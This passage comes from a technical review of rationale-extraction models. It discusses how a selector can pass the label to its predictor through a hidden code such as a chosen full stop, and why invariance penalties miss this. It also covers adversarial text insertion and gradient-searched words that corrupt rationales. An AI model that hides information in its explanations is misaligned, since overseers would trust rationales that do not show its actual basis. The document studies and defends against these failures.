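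### Hiding which features the selector chose

Another remedy is to hide the selection pattern from the predictor. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of ice cream sales that depend only on whether the temperature reaches 25°C. Most extractors replace unselected features with zero. A selector can then drop the temperature only on warm days, and the predictor learns to treat zero as "warm". The predictions stay correct even though the rationale for warm days leaves out the temperature.

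Their method replaces unselected features with random values from the data:

z = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x̂

where x̂ holds the random values. If these follow the distribution that the missing features would have, given the selected ones, the predictor cannot tell which features are original. This distribution is difficult to model, so Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature independently, and they found no such codes in their experiments. The experiments used synthetic tables, credit records, digits and genetic data, but not reviews. The mask can also take values between 0 and 1, so it has the same leak as soft edge weights in graphs.

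### What an invariance penalty can detect

InvRat addresses correlations in the training data that, as Chang and colleagues write, "can change at test time". A correlation created by the selector holds in every environment, because the same selector processes them all. With the full-stop code, the rationale determines the label exactly, so the predictors with and without the environment label both have zero loss. The gap between their losses is therefore also zero, and no value of λ penalizes the code.

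An imperfect code may leave a small gap. Suppose the selector picks a full stop from 90% of favorable reviews and 10% of unfavorable ones, and a comma from the rest. If both environments have equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable reviews, the gap is still zero. If 60% of reviews are favorable in one environment and 40% in the other, the environment label lowers the loss from 0.325 to 0.318. This gap comes from the difference in class balance and disappears as the code becomes perfect.

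A code can also carry the information that the penalty is meant to protect. Suppose the selector reads the smell sentence and outputs a full stop when that sentence is positive. The full stop then has the same stable relation to the score as the smell sentence, so it satisfies the penalty, and the prediction stays accurate when the link between smell and palate changes. But a reader sees only a full stop. If the selector bases the code on the palate sentence instead, the full stop has the same gap as that sentence, and the penalty can detect it. InvRat can therefore restrict which information reaches the predictor, but it can't ensure that the rationale shows that information.

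The causal-effect criterion can even reward a code. If the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 1 with a full stop and 0.5 without one, removing the full stop lowers that probability by 0.5. If the predictor instead always predicts "unfavorable" from an empty rationale, the drop is 1, the highest possible score.

Liu and colleagues also meant MCD to handle correlations created by the selector, but the separation criterion does not exclude codes either. Their argument holds once the rationale contains the smell sentence. But if the selector can recognize the label without error, a full stop used as a code gives the same label probabilities as the whole review, so the MCD loss is also zero. The theorem treats the rationale as a fixed part of the text, while a code depends on selecting different parts of different reviews. MCD may still discourage codes in practice because it also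 trains its predictor on full reviews.

An invariance test could expose the code if the environments differed in the selector instead of the data. A2I's attacker provides this difference by picking full stops from unfavorable reviews. In an equal mixture of full stops from the selector and the attacker, the label is favorable half the time, but knowing which of the two picked a full stop is enough to determine the label. The gap therefore rises from zero to 0.693, the maximum for two classes. The attacker could not produce this gap with a phrase that occurs only in favorable reviews.

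## Does selecting first make predictions more robust? Tests with added text

The attacker that Liu and colleagues train in A2I can select only text already in the review. Other researchers insert misleading text into the input, which tests one of the original hopes for rationale extractors, that a model that discards most of its input will also discard the misleading parts. Most of these experiments use extractors trained without environments or causal criteria, so they show the effect of selection alone.

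### The argument for robustness

Since the predictor receives only the rationale, misleading text that the selector leaves out cannot affect the prediction.

This guarantee requires a binary mask applied to the input itself. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, measured how much this matters for images. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The hardest test pictures reverse this pairing. When correct outlines of the birds were used to remove the background from the input, accuracy on the hardest group was 97.2%. Applying the same outlines to the network's internal features instead gave 84.0%, because those features already contained information from the background.

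The weak point is the condition that the selector leaves out the misleading text. The selector reads the whole input, so the added text can affect it too. Let c be the share of inputs in which the added text enters the rationale, A₀ the accuracy when it stays out, and A₁ the accuracy when it gets in. Accuracy on the altered inputs is then

(1 − c)A₀ + cA₁

A full-text model always receives the added text, so its c is 1. An extractor benefits from a small c, but its A₁ may be lower because a few misleading words make up more of a short rationale than of a whole review. The punctuation marks in the film reviews are an example.

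### Five tasks and three kinds of added text

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, by Chen and colleagues, was the first broad test. It covers five tasks:

- **FEVER:** decide whether a passage supports a claim.
- **MultiRC:** decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct.
- **SQuAD:** find the answer to a question in a passage.
- **Beer:** predict whether a review rates a beer's appearance as good or bad.
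- **Hotel:** predict whether a review rates a hotel's cleanliness as good or bad.

The selectors choose whole sentences in the first three tasks and single words in the two review tasks. Both extractors learn from the labels alone and use BERT for the selector and the predictor. VIB (variational information bottleneck) samples its masks during training and keeps the highest-scoring fixed share of the text at test time. SPECTRA finds each mask without sampling, by solving an optimization problem with a limit on length. The comparison model is a BERT classifier that reads the full text.

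Chen and colleagues added one sentence to the beginning or end of each test input, without changing the correct label. They tested two kinds of addition, a string of random words and a random sentence from Wikipedia. The models had seen neither in training. Both lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points, even for the full-text model, so selection had little damage to prevent.

The third version added adversarial text. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". For a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place, it was "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago". Favorable reviews received an unfavorable remark about something else, such as a car or a cup of tea, and unfavorable reviews received a favorable one. The table gives percentage scores before and after this addition, averaged over the two positions, using F1 for SQuAD and accuracy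 for the rest.

| Task | Share of text selected | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues compare how much each model's score drops when text is added, and by that measure the extractors are more robust than the full-text model on every task except Hotel. But a model with a lower initial score has less room to drop. On MultiRC, all three models score between 63% and 64% after the text is added, so the extractors' small drops mostly reflect their lower accuracy on unaltered passages. On SQuAD, the extractors lose about 20 points and the full-text model loses 28, but the full-text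 model still scores higher on the altered passages.

The final scores are much less favorable to the extractors. They beat the full-text model in five of the ten comparisons, and only three of those leads exceed one point: VIB on FEVER (4.7 points) and both extractors on Beer (28.5 and 30.2). On Beer, the full-text model fell below 68.9%, the score from always predicting the more common label, while the extractors lost less than 6 points.

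Even on FEVER, where VIB is 4.7 points more accurate than the full-text model on altered passages, it is 2.9 points less accurate on unaltered ones. It would therefore be more accurate overall only if more than about 38% of passages were altered.

### Why selection failed on hotel reviews

To see what the selectors let through, Chen and colleagues define the attack capture rate. For each input, it is the share of the inserted text that ends up in the rationale:

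capture rate = average of |inserted text ∩ rationale| / |inserted text|

A perfectly robust selector would have a rate of zero. On hotel reviews, the rate was 18.4% for VIB and 31.6% for SPECTRA. Even rates this low can matter, because one word can be enough to change the prediction. A selector that takes only "filthy" from the five-word sentence "My car is very filthy" has a rate of 20%.

The choice of adjective makes a large difference. VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time when the added sentence described a car as "dirty" or "clean", but only 50% of the time when it used "old" or "new". On beer reviews, the VIB model selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. A selector trained on cleanliness ratings learns to select words like "dirty", apparently regardless of whether they describe a hotel room.

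Word choice explains why the selectors took the adjective, but not why they did worse than the full-text model, which read the same adjective and still reached 79.3%. The full-text model probably did better because it also read everything the guest had written about the room, while the extractor kept only 15% of the review. If VIB's accuracy stays at 94.0% whenever it leaves the adjective out, it would have to select the adjective in fewer than about 42% of reviews to match the full-text model.

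### Position and human rationales

The position of the added sentence also matters. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. On FEVER and MultiRC, capture rates fell as the sentence moved toward the end of the passage. The models seem to have learned where useful text usually appears as well as what it looks like.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of VIB to match human rationales. The table groups the FEVER results by what the rationale contained, for passages with the sentence inserted at the beginning. Each cell gives the share of passages and the accuracy on them, both in percent.

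| Contents of the rationale | VIB | VIB with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence but not the inserted sentence | 32 / 91.1 | 11 / 92.4 |
| Both | 34 / 83.3 | 77 / 85.5 |
| Inserted sentence but not the evidence | 22 / 73.6 | 12 / 74.1 |
| Neither | 12 / 77.7 | 0 / 68.0 |

Predictions are most accurate when the selector finds the evidence and leaves out the inserted sentence, which is consistent with the argument for robustness. But the selector did this in only a third of passages. VIB selects 40% of the sentences in a passage but selected the inserted one 56% of the time, probably because that sentence reuses much of the claim's wording.

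VIB's advantage on FEVER therefore can't come only from keeping the inserted sentence out of the rationale. When the rationale included that sentence, VIB was still right about 79% of the time, close to the full-text model's average. Training on changing selections may have made its predictor less sensitive to any single sentence. The groups of passages may also differ in difficulty, so the table isn't enough to identify the cause.

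Training on human rationales raised the share of passages with a captured sentence to 88%. It also made the drops larger (8.8 points against 5.2 on FEVER, 5.0 against 1.8 on MultiRC, and 30.0 against 20.6 on SQuAD). This was because human rationales improved accuracy on unaltered passages but made little difference once the sentence was added. The final scores with and without human rationales were 81.4 and 82.6 on FEVER, 63.7 and 63.6 on MultiRC, and 56.5 for both on SQuAD.

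### Training the selector to ignore additions

If the selector is the weak point, researchers can train it directly. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the selector for choosing them, which requires no advance knowledge of the attack. After this training, VIB selected the adversarial sentence in 9% of FEVER passages, down from 56%. Its accuracy on altered passages rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its accuracy on unaltered ones.

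The same training helped a full-text model much less. That model learned to mark the human rationale as a second task, but it still used every sentence to predict the label. Its accuracy on altered FEVER passages rose by 1.6 points, compared with 4.7 for the VIB version trained on human rationales. On MultiRC the gains were smaller, at 0.8 points for the full-text model and 2.0 for the VIB version. This is fairly good evidence that a mask helps once the selector has learned what to exclude.

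In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) added attacks to the training texts. They altered claims and questions in a similar way, inserted the resulting sentences, and trained the selector with labels marking the inserted words. The table shows results for BERT on unaltered and altered test texts, again using F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets. SQuAD has no human rationales.

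| Model and training | MultiRC | FEVER | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 68.6 / 62.6 | 88.2 / 78.9 | 86.4 / 62.8 |
| Full text, altered examples | 67.3 / 61.6 | 88.5 / 84.8 | 86.0 / 80.4 |
| Extractor, human rationales | 70.0 / 64.4 | 88.0 / 76.7 | – |
| Extractor, altered examples, inserted words marked | 69.6 / 66.2 | 87.1 / 87.7 | 86.5 / 83.1 |
| Extractor, altered examples, human rationales | 70.5 / 69.4 | 87.5 / 87.5 | – |

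The extractor that learned which words were inserted lost little or nothing on MultiRC and FEVER, where its capture rates were 1.4% and 0.2%. But much of the improvement on FEVER and SQuAD comes from the altered training examples, which also help a full-text model. Across all three datasets and two language models, the extractor beat a full-text model trained on the same examples by an average of 2.4 points. On MultiRC with BERT, the full-text model reached 65.9% when trained with ten altered copies of each example, close to the extractor's 66.2%.

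This extractor also explains very little, because it kept 97% to 100% of the original words. It mainly filters out added text and doesn't show a reader which of the original words mattered. The extractor in the last row was at least as robust as this one, or nearly so, but kept only 14% of the original words on MultiRC and 24% on FEVER. An extractor can therefore select a short rationale and still make robust predictions.

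Human rationales alone again gave little protection against inserted text. Without altered examples in training, the BERT extractor captured 87.5% of the inserted words on MultiRC but only 8.2% of the original ones. Annotators mark text that relates to the question, and Zhang and colleagues built their insertions from the question.

### Additions that change only the explanation

The inserted text can also leave the answer alone and damage the rationale. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for nonsense words with this effect. They inserted five groups of five words, the same 25 for every text in a dataset, and improved them step by step:

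1. Run the extractor on the texts with the current words inserted.
2. Use the model's gradients to find 15 candidate replacements for one of the words.
3. Keep the replacement that changes the selection most while changing the prediction least.
4. Move on to the next word, and repeat until the words stop changing.

A second version of the search rewards selections that consist only of the inserted words. For SPECTRA on beer reviews, the table compares such a search with hand-written sentences like those Chen and colleagues used. All figures are percentages.

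| Added text | Accuracy | Agreement with gold rationale | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words found by search | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51.1 |
| Hand-written sentences | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 | 14.9 |

The attack with hand-written sentences changes many predictions but hardly affects how plausible the rationales look, while the attack with searched words makes the rationales much less plausible without changing accuracy. Tests of an extractor therefore need to measure both accuracy and plausibility.

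Accuracy probably held up because the rationale kept most of the evidence. About 83% of the words that annotators had marked and SPECTRA had originally selected remained in the rationale, and the inserted words were mostly added to them rather than replacing them. The stable accuracy may also be weak evidence of robust prediction, since these tests require annotated beer reviews, nearly all of which have positive labels.

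All five extractors in the study were vulnerable, including VIB and the folded extractor. Neither BERT nor training on human rationales fixed the problem. Models with BERT generally lost more agreement with the gold rationales in absolute terms, but they started higher, so their relative loss was smaller. The researchers then trained the standard extractor on altered texts from *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021). That paper had reduced the success rate of attacks on predictions by up to 69%, but training on its altered texts did not make the rationales noticeably more stable.

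The attack has practical limits. The search needs access to the model's internals, although the words it found also worked somewhat less well on other extractors. A person would also easily notice 25 nonsense words in a beer review of about 143 words.

### Other domains and later years

Most changes in data involve no attacker. For example, a company may train a model on restaurant reviews and then use it on film reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested two extractors, HardKuma and FRESH, on 12 such changes among film, restaurant and product reviews. HardKuma is a version of Lei and colleagues' design with smoother sampling. FRESH trains a model on the full text, picks the words that were most important to it, and trains a second model on those words alone.

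HardKuma's scores did not differ significantly from those of a comparable full-text model in 9 of the 12 cases. The same was true of FRESH in 5 cases. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that extractors perform comparably to full-text models in new domains and also offer faithful rationales. However, with only five runs per model, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good.

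On average, HardKuma scored 2.6 points below the full-text model on its own domain and 2.2 points below it on new domains. The gap was about the same in both, so selection did not make the model more robust to the change of domain. FRESH, with its best method of ranking words, averaged 2.9 points below the full-text model on its own domain and 5.4 points below it on new ones. Much of that larger gap comes from models trained on restaurant reviews. When tested on single sentences from film reviews, FRESH trained on restaurant reviews scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

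One reason may be that selectors apply what they learned in the training domain to the new one. HardKuma selected 57% of the words in film-review sentences when trained on such sentences, but only 14% when trained on long restaurant reviews. The choice of words changes too. In a comment on a food product, a model trained on food reviews gave weight to "delicious", while models trained on music products relied on general words such as "good". A selector is unlikely to keep a word it has rarely seen in training, and the predictor never receives the words that the selector drops.

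Changes over time have a less regular effect. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, tested HardKuma, SPECTRA and FRESH on texts written after the training data. HardKuma's F1 on news topics fell from 85% to 77% on the latest articles. SPECTRA's F1 fell from 50% to about 40% on fact-checking but rose on reviews of pantry products. HardKuma and SPECTRA did about as well as full-text models on later texts where they had also done so on texts from the training period. As with the change of domain, an extractor's performance on familiar data was a better guide to its performance on new data than the fact that it selects text first.

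A model can also use rationales without a mask. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on full texts and penalized attention that differed from human rationales. One task was to recognize arguments on topics that were not in the training data. BERT's F1 on this task rose by a factor of 1.14, compared with 1.01 on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo, the two models that read text only from left to right, did not benefit on this task. The penalty improved each model's average score in only 6 to 8 of the 14 task versions.

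They also tested whether more informative rationales help more. They measured sufficiency by deleting everything except the rationale and recording how much the probability of the correct label fell. A small drop, which means high sufficiency, did not reliably predict where training with rationales would help, so it is a poor reason to expect a rationale to improve predictions in a new domain. The models often classified the texts with the largest drops correctly, perhaps because the surrounding words also supplied useful evidence.

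### Masks in newer models

The best recent evidence for selecting first comes from image models. Aniraj and colleagues trained a selector to find parts of an object and a predictor that receives only those parts, with the rest of the image masked. On ImageNet-9, a test that places objects on other backgrounds, the model was 93.5% accurate when the new background suited the object and 91.1% when it was random. A model with the same type of pretraining but no mask reached 93.1% and 87.1%, so masking helped mainly on random backgrounds. The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, where fine-tuning the pretrained model without a mask gave 95.8% on the hardest group and masking raised this to 97.0%.

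The bottleneck is only part of the reason for this success. Aniraj and colleagues also reward masks that form coherent parts of objects, to steer the selector away from spurious features. If a part still captures something spurious, a user can remove it from every picture without retraining. Text has no equally simple clue to where the evidence ends and the background begins.

With large language models, a common defense is to prompt the model to identify irrelevant text. *EXCISE* (2026) studies medical questions that contain a distracting sentence, such as a joke or a remark about another person. A language model can label such a sentence irrelevant and still use it as a clue, so asking for a selection doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the rest, as a mask does. EXCISE instead finds the sentence with the most influence on the answer and blocks attention to it, but only if the model's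 internal activity indicates that the sentence is inconsistent with the rest of the case. In one example, a distractor changed the answer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from C to B, and blocking the sentence restored C. EXCISE reverses the usual order of rationale extraction by starting from the full text and removing one sentence.

### Learned shortcuts and inserted text

Text inserted at test time can exploit associations the model learned correctly, as well as shortcuts. "The tea looks horrible" misleads the model because words like "horrible" indicate a bad appearance score in the training reviews.

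Invariance training addresses only shortcuts. In the beer example, InvRat is meant to select the smell sentence, so its training does not discourage it from selecting a negative sentence about smell. If someone adds "The tea smells horrible" to a favorable review and the selector picks this sentence instead of the reviewer's own, the predictor gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1. Chang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because the insertion changes the relation between the smell sentence and the score.

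The theorem does cover some insertions. If the added sentence were about the taste of the tea, an extractor that had learned the palate shortcut might select it, while an ideal invariant extractor would not. Invariance can protect against added text that resembles a shortcut, but not against added text that resembles the real evidence. Most of Chen and colleagues' adversarial sentences resemble the real evidence, since they mention appearance in beer reviews and cleanliness in hotel reviews.

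Training with inserted Wikipedia sentences teaches the selector to ignore text that doesn't belong in a review, but leaves it just as likely to select a punctuation mark that predicts the label in every training review. This training could be combined with an invariance penalty, but the attack studies of 2022 and 2024 did not include an extractor trained with one.
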